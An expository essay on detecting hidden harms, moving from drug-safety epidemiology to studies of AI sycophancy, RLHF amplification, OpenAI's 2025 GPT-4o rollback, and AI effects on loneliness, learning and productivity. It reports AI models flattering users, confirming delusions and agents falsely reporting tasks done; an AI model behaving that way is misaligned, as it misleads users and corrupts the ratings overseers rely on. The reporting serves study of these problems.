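Li and colleagues recommend taking the background rate and the observed cases from the same database. Researchers can also compare patients with themselves. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on the same British medical records. When they compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who did not, current use of rofecoxib raised the risk of these events by 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 29%). When they compared the three months before each event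 with earlier periods in the same person's life, it raised the risk by 83% (53% to 118%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the results was due more to the choice of method than to chance. The first method found harm after three years of sales, and the second after two.

Harms that are easy to notice may not be the largest. Hill noted that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers, while smokers died of coronary thrombosis, a type of heart attack, at no more than twice the rate. He thought something else in smokers' lives, such as diet or lack of exercise, could explain the heart deaths much more easily than the lung cancer deaths. But lung cancer accounted for less than half of the extra deaths among the British doctors who smoked. Depression is more common than heart attacks, so if a social media app or a chatbot slightly increased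 it, the harm would be at least as hard to detect as rofecoxib's.

### How far to trust the table

With so few cases, some signs could look useful by coincidence. Suppose all seven were worthless, and a coin toss decided whether each one appeared in each technology. A sign would look useful if it appeared in at least three of the four suspect technologies but not in phones. Each sign would have a 16% chance of doing that, and there would be a 70% chance that at least one of the seven did.

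Hindsight also makes the early signs look more reliable. Historians remember Clark's 1922 letter about lead dust because he was right. Patadia and colleagues found that European health records could have revealed a strong signal linking rofecoxib to heart attacks in 2000, but they already knew to look for heart attacks, and they acknowledge that their method did not correct for other differences between patients. Someone searching those records in 2000 without that knowledge would have had to check many drugs against many diseases, and would probably have found plenty of false alarms.

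People who know these histories well can still raise a false alarm, as happened with mobile phones. The European Environment Agency, which published Needleman and Gee's chapter on lead, issued early warnings about phones and head cancer in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Hill's lecture gives nine features to consider before deciding that a link is causal, such as its strength and whether the risk rises with the dose. *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* applied all nine to phones and concluded that radio waves cause glioma. Larger and better studies have since made this link very unlikely.

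Hill did not intend his nine criteria as a checklist. Lucas and McMichael note in *Association or causation* that none of them is enough to establish a cause, and that the only essential one is that the cause comes before its effect. Researchers can test an early sign by checking what else should be true if the danger is real. If phones cause glioma, for example, the tumours should cluster where the head absorbs the most energy. *Recent advances in the effects of microwave radiation on brains* reports one study that found they don't.

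### When to study and when to restrict

Most of the signs in the table justify research and little more. A plausible mechanism, accumulation, regret, or a small excess of illness among the heaviest users is a good reason to pay for independent studies, and so is a lack of such studies. The research should start while some people are still unexposed and before the background rate has changed.

Restrictions need stronger evidence, such as a large excess of serious injuries that rises with the dose and shows up in studies using different methods. The case for restricting a product is stronger when it harms non-users, because they can't protect themselves by refusing it. Hidden findings justify forcing a company to disclose its data, but they don't prove that the product is dangerous, since companies may also withhold weak or flawed studies.

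How strong the evidence must be before restricting a product depends on the product. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before stopping people from smoking cigarettes or eating the fats and sugar they like. A mistaken ban does more harm when people enjoy the product, but their enjoyment doesn't make it safer. Hill's examples consider only the harm of restricting a harmless product, and waiting too long to restrict cigarettes did far more harm than that.

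By these standards, the signs visible in 1925 justified at least making the sale of leaded gasoline conditional on the long-term studies that the government's committee later requested.

A restriction can also cover only the people at risk. In 1965 a doctor reported that thalidomide was effective against a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. A permanent ban for everyone would have kept the drug from those patients as well as from pregnant women.

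## What do users' ratings of AI answers miss?

AI companies use people's ratings to judge their models and to train them, much as Medicare used patient surveys to assess hospitals and to adjust their payments. A rating therefore affects the answers other people get later. If users can't tell that an answer has misled them, training on their ratings may make misleading answers more common.

### How a slight bias grows

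A company first trains a model to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second model, called a *preference model*, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Finally, the company adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

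Preference models usually assume that

Pr(people prefer answer A to answer B) = Λ(score of A − score of B)

where Λ is the logistic function, as in the survey about giving up AI tools. If people choose A 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Training can magnify this small difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens with *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user has made a factual mistake, and the model can either agree with her or correct her. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, their result simplifies to

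odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × score gap)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In this illustrative example, the model initially agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement 55% of the time.

| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
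| 20 | 93% |

When raters slightly prefer corrections, the same arithmetic makes corrections more common, which helps users. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Even so, a model was more sycophantic overall after the full training than before it.

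The researchers suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person probably holds the misconception herself. They haven't tested this, but users rate answers to their own questions when they click the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer.

Developers now also use training signals other than human approval. For code and mathematics, they can reward answers that pass a test or a proof checker, which flattery doesn't help a model do. They also train models to follow written principles, sometimes using examples generated by other models. But Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) say in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that methods based on people's immediate judgements of single answers still dominate, and that methods based on principles also mostly assess one answer at a time. Nobody can write an automatic test for good marriage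 advice, so human approval probably matters more there than for code.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

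OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed, among other things, how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the update, which it later admitted "was the wrong call".

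Users also helped expose the problem. Many complained publicly, and OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the release. People can notice flattery when it is crude and frequent, but a milder version might have stayed in ChatGPT for much longer.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but someone who never discovers the advice was bad will stay satisfied. Denton and colleagues point out that companies that run recommendation algorithms also shifted their focus from clicks to long-term value, and then mostly measured this by whether users kept coming back. OpenAI's later promise to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good is more useful,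 because it doesn't depend on users noticing the problem.

### Agreement that sounds objective

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They excluded answers that took no clear side. On average, the models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did.

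The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time and the models' average was 48% higher, which would put it at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This selection guaranteed a human rate of zero, which probably exaggerates the gap a little, though the researchers got similar results with other human judges.

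The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, so the models are now old. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared.

Sycophantic answers often sound balanced. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* quotes a model's answer to a user who asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

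Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person in their position, then read an AI answer that either endorsed or condemned their conduct. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to side with or against them. The table compares people who got the agreeing AI with those who got the disagreeing one.

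| Effect of the agreeing AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, people called the agreeing AI objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. They might have discounted the flattery if they had recognised it. They could tell whether an answer supported them, but apparently not whether they deserved the support. The fairness of advice is a credence quality, one that people can't easily judge even after receiving the advice, as car owners often can't tell whether a repair was needed.

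The experiments with imagined conflicts give better evidence of bad judgement, because other people had agreed on who was in the wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. There was also no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the difference may be because the disagreeing AI made people too ready to blame themselves.

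For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People given the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful, and felt better after them, than people given the neutral version. But they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

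That effect is small, and the researchers had planned to measure it only as an exploratory outcome. They also chose topics on which uncritical support was likely to be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Still, a rating of the conversation could not have revealed the effect, because the conversation went well and the user lost something elsewhere in life. Other trials of how chatbots affect loneliness and learning face the same difficulty.

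In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Half a million rated conversations

Experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for warning signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with no relevant risk, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of *disempowerment potential*, meaning the potential to distort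 a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

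At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. This happened most often through sycophancy. A user would describe a suspicion, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching him, and Claude would reply with words like "CONFIRMED". He would then build a more elaborate theory on that answer and ask again.

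Most of these conversations may have done no harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. They regard these figures as lower limits, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to return to tell it.

They then compared how often users gave a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down to different kinds of conversation, using over 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

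| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User seems to have made a value judgement that was not her own | Well below average |
| User seems to have acted against her own values | Well below average |

The first row shows that, among rated conversations, those with a thumbs-up are more likely to have disempowerment potential than those with a thumbs-down. This gives a likelihood ratio above 1 in the calculation of how much popularity shows about safety, as with habit-forming products.

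False beliefs and regretted actions can both do serious damage, but users usually notice only the regretted actions. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, saw it go badly and returned to say things like "it wasn't me". They knew something had gone wrong, so their ratings could reflect it. Others came to believe in a conspiracy, and some ended relationships or lost money because of it. Most of them still believed it and thought Claude had helped them discover the truth, so they couldn't mark its answers down for misleading them.

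Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They recognised regretted actions partly by users' expressions of regret, and adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", so low ratings from the first group and high ratings from the second are unsurprising. The figures therefore can't show how much a false belief raises a rating, or how users rate bad actions they never regret. But they show that an AI company can receive a thumbs-up for a conversation that has seriously misled someone, and training on that rating would encourage more answers like it.

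The finding that users rate risky conversations highly has other weaknesses. Few users rate anything, and those who do may differ from the rest. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for personal advice might rate more generously than people who want code fixed, though the same pattern appeared within each topic. The AI classifier also makes mistakes. Its labels were within one level of human labels over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still have labeled many "mild" cases "moderate".

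### What a standard preference model rewarded

Companies don't have to train on raw thumbs-ups, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, for instance by asking for a moral judgement on the user's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 answers to each. The researchers then drew random samples of different sizes from these answers and selected the one in each sample that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, they should be more common among the selected answers when the samples were larger.

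When the standard preference model selected the answers, the proportion that were disempowering changed little. Better answers were available, since a selector that always avoided disempowering ones could find them. So the preference model did not have the bias found in users' ratings, but it did little to correct the behaviour.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the AI that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed no different. Such random errors hide real effects, so the preference model may have had a modest leaning in either direction. The prompts were also unlike ordinary use, and other companies' preference models may behave differently.

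### People who want to be told what to do

Perhaps users rate these conversations highly because they got what they wanted. According to Anthropic, users asked questions like "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers, without Claude pushing them to give up their judgement. People defer to doctors, lawyers and older relatives, often wisely. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have one written for her, and calling her disempowered seems patronising. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, and that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

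This is a good reason not to treat every conversation with disempowerment potential as a failure. It also means a high rating may accurately reflect whether a user felt understood, which is sometimes all she wanted. Denton and colleagues warn that replacing users' preferences with a developer's idea of their long-term good risks paternalism, since people and cultures disagree about what a good life is.

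But deferring to an adviser is wise only if the adviser is reliable, and Cheng and colleagues' participants could not tell flattery from fair advice. The defence is also weak when a user holds a false belief. A man who asks whether his colleagues are spying on him presumably wants the truth, and he would not thank a chatbot for an answer he knew was wrong.

Developers can correct for this bias while still using ratings. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient change is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and keep the rate of agreement at 20%. But the developer has to know when the user is mistaken, which is easy if the user names the wrong capital city and much harder if she describes an argument with her sister.

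## What happens to AI users that they do not notice themselves?

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning her sister gets a good recipe. She can rate the answer fairly, but she probably won't notice the conversation she didn't have. If she is a little lonelier a year later, she has no reason to connect it with ChatGPT. To find effects like this, researchers have to measure how users' lives are going, separately from their opinions of the product, and compare users with people who went without it.

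### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a deactivation experiment like the earlier ones on Facebook and Instagram. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the common assistants.

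Hardly any of these people treated ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it mostly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
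| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | 0.58 |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Participants' emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. When those who had stopped using AI for two weeks described their social lives afterwards, 42% reported improvements and 42% reported little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

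Participants reported how lonely they felt, but they didn't have to work out how ChatGPT affected them, because the researchers compared the groups. As in the Facebook and Instagram trial, people's expectations may still have influenced their answers, especially since the control group's one-day break was a much smaller sacrifice than a two-week one.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers tested loneliness and emotional state as separate main hypotheses but didn't adjust for testing both. The simplest adjustment would double the first p-value to 0.056. They also chose the sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, and when a sample is small for the size of the effect, a significant estimate is often too high.

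Dropout is another weakness. The final survey reached 86% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus, but only 74% of the control group, who could earn less than $6. If the people who left the control group were doing better than those who stayed, the results would make the control group look lonelier than it was. But for this to explain the whole effect, the extra dropouts' loneliness would need to have improved by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's, which seems unlikely. By the follow-up, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the controls were still answering.

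The larger effect at follow-up is puzzling, because participants were free to use AI again by then. The two-week group reported using it much less than the controls did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had made during the break, or perhaps the follow-up figure is partly due to chance.

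The trial also included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. In the data behind the estimate of AI's consumer surplus, over a quarter of users would have refused $150 to give up AI tools for a month. Those users may benefit most from AI or depend on it most, so stopping could affect them differently.

Participants who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer gained more from stopping, but how much time they spent on it each day made no difference. We would expect this if people gradually lose the habit of asking each other for help, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants and had no part in the design or analysis.

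The trial is decent evidence that practical use of AI makes people slightly lonelier, but it needs repeating with more people over a longer time. If the effect is real, it is a good example of a diffuse harm.

### Practising with help

AI can also affect how much people learn, and they may misjudge this because getting an answer with help feels much like being able to get it alone. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school maths pupils. Pupils who practised with GPT-4 solved more problems than those without it. But they scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in a later exam without help, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Those who had used GPT-4 did not think they had learned less.

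Other pupils used a version with guardrails, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. They did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI, although they thought they had done better. The guardrails largely prevented the harm, but pupils overestimated how well they had done with either version.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect in an experiment with 211 American undergraduates in spring 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use any AI tool, and about two thirds of that group did. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

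| | AI forbidden | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers straight after studying | 56% | 63% |
| Correct answers a week later | 50% | 55% |
| Self-rated knowledge straight after studying, out of 10 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The gain was 0.27 standard deviations on both tests, which is large for an educational experiment. Students allowed to use AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, and the researchers estimate that this could explain up to about a third of that gain.

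The students' self-ratings showed none of this benefit. But when asked directly how AI affected test scores, students who had been allowed to use it estimated that it had added 3.8 percentage points to their own, close to the measured 5.1. Students who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have added 25. Using AI and then taking a test without it seems to have made students much better judges of its effect.

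How students use AI may explain why the two experiments disagree. In the undergraduates' chat logs, 49% of AI users mainly asked for explanations and similar help, while 32% mainly had the AI do the work. Those who had the AI do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write unaided. Students who had asked for explanations kept most of their gains in test scores, though some of these estimates are imprecise. The students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

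The undergraduates also had little reason to hurry, since they couldn't leave early, whereas a student at home can use AI to finish sooner and do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mostly among students who finished their homework suspiciously fast.

Across 13 randomised experiments, AI improved learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, so it does not generally stop people learning. But many of these experiments used specially designed tutors, and a student with an ordinary chatbot can always ask for the answer.

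### Skills that people already have

People might also lose skills they acquired before AI. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in 2025 among experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

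Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Neither the doctor nor the patient can notice an adenoma that the doctor has missed, so user satisfaction would not reveal this problem.

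The study compared different patients before and after a change, without assigning them at random. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Contractor and Reyes call the results "consistent with deskilling", and the study's design doesn't support a much stronger claim.

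Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who learned with an AI assistant did substantially worse than the others on a test taken without it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which AI helped customer-support workers learn.

Losing a skill isn't necessarily a net harm. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. Losing a skill matters more for a doctor, who may have to work without the AI when it fails and needs to recognise when it has made a mistake.

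### Felt and measured speed

Programmers can believe that AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

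Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI now. But the programmers misjudged their own speed on familiar work, even after months in the trial, and better tools don't automatically make people better at judging how fast they work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, and the results appear in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

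| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but the researchers think AI was probably helping more than these figures suggest. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

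METR is running out of programmers it can study working without AI, because they don't want to go back to working that way. Researchers who studied lead also ran out of unexposed people, in their case because nobody could avoid the exhaust.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that compared a new AI model with an older one. It randomly assigned people to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the tools are improving quickly, at least for this task, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

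METR has also looked at a whole company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Programmers who feel that AI makes them faster are now very likely right, though they may still misjudge by how much.

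Users may also misjudge how much the extra speed is worth. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI had tripled their speed but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, according to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but she hasn't saved a week if she would never have spent that long on it. Both figures are self-reported, as was the 20% speed-up that was actually a slowdown.

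### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Some people use chatbots mainly for company, and at first this often makes them feel less lonely. In short experiments, talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker. A lonely person who feels better after an evening's chat is probably right that it helped that evening.

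Trials that last for weeks are less encouraging. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial, led by Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia, with nearly 300 new university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a real person became measurably less lonely. The chatbot did no better or worse than the journal.

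Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), also found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. They assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Some people did say the chatbot had affected their relationships, especially those who saw it as more human.

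OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation, and none of these assignments had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, possibly because unhappy people wanted to use it more. As *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots helped or harmed people overall.

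Studies that follow people for a year have more worrying findings but are less able to separate cause from effect. One tracked more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people turned to chatbots for company, and that those who did tended to become lonelier later.

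*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026. People who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot, but heavier use in general went with higher well-being. The study is weak evidence that chatbots made anyone unhappy, because it was a single survey and people with fewer friends were already more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

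The survey also suggests that users don't always recognise what they use a chatbot for. Only 12% named companionship as their main purpose, yet 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year. People who started as heavy users tended to remain so, and those who did spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later, and the estimated effect through continued use was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. It measured their chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness might have led people to withdraw and chat more.

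These studies also give little support to the idea that most companion users are addicted. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Heavier users were more likely to have continued, but people also keep up hobbies they enjoy, such as gardening. To show addiction, researchers would need evidence that people keep using a chatbot against their own wishes and that this use damages their lives.

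Companion chatbots probably give lonely people short-term relief, but there is no good evidence that they cure loneliness. It is unclear whether they deepen it over a year. A year-long trial that assigned people to use or avoid the chatbots would help, though it would be hard to persuade enough people to stay in it.

### Impressions and measurements compared

The two randomised trials in this table that measured social life followed people for about five weeks at most, while many people have now used ChatGPT for over three years.

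| Study | What people felt | What researchers measured | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks without AI assistants | 42% noticed better social interactions, 42% little or no change | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and was 0.16 lower at follow-up | Two weeks after the trial |
| Maths practice with GPT-4 | No sense of having learned less | Exam scores 0.19 standard deviations lower | Exam after practice |
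| Undergraduates studying with AI | No difference in self-rated knowledge | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher | One week |
| Programmers, early 2025 | About 20% faster | Tasks took 19% longer | None |
| Colonoscopy without AI after its introduction | Not measured | Share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Three months |
| Companion chatbot or word games | Some reported effects on their relationships | No significant effect on social health | Three weeks |
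| Character.AI users | About half described a friend, companion or partner | Continued heavy use went with slightly lower well-being, cause unclear | About a year |

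## Which harms of AI escape the user's view altogether?

Researchers can find out whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier by comparing users with people who have stopped using it. This comparison would still miss harms to people other than the user and harms hidden in work nobody has checked. If a mother buys her son an AI subscription, his classmates' parents may feel they have to buy one too. If she gets a refund through a chatbot, a call centre may hire one person fewer. She may also be pleased with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, when it has wrongly reported that a job is finished.

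### Parents who buy what they would rather ban

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured the pressure on parents in two experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers. Each parent gave four prices they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of local teenagers used AI. A random draw like the one in the TikTok and Instagram study gave parents a reason to answer honestly.

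The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. As that share went from 20% to 80%, the price rose by more than 60%, which implies an increase from roughly $18 to $29.

Fear of falling behind seems to explain parents' choices better than an informational cascade, in which parents would take other families' use as a sign that AI works well. To test for a cascade, the researchers told another 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, both real figures from earlier survey samples. Parents who saw the higher figure did not rate AI's quality significantly higher. Among parents who let their child use AI but would prefer that no student did, about 20% mentioned fear of falling behind in their own words, and no other reason was more common.

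The researchers also told a random half of the parents that AI had harmed pupils' learning in the Turkish maths experiment. These parents came to expect AI to harm students' thinking, while the others still expected it to help. In the main experiment, 57% of the informed parents would have preferred that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the others. But both groups would pay about the same for the subscription (p = 0.747 for the difference).

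Parents can be caught in something like a product market trap, which makes the speed of adoption a poor measure of value. If an AI subscription cost $25, the average parent would refuse it when a fifth of teenagers use AI but buy it when four fifths do, with the same opinion of the product both times. Each sale adds to the pressure on families who haven't bought, so sales can speed up without anyone learning that the product is good, and even while people are learning that it may be harmful.

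Adding up what each family would pay also overstates the benefit. If AI moves one pupil up the class ranking, it moves another down. Once every family has bought it, the ranking may be back where it started, and the only gain is whatever the pupils have learned.

The evidence for peer pressure is stronger than the evidence that parents ignore risks. A parent who plans to supervise her son can believe a warning about unrestricted use and still sensibly buy the subscription. In the second experiment, which didn't mention AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but the effect was still small. About 93% of the teenagers had already used AI, so the experiments measured demand for a better version rather than the decision to start. Asking for four prices in a row may also have led some parents to raise each one.

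### When sensible choices add up to a loss

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a game in which people can all end up worse off even though each of them uses AI sensibly. People work in pairs and split the value of what they produce. Each person can do their part of the work, have AI do it, or do nothing, and people gradually copy whoever is doing best.

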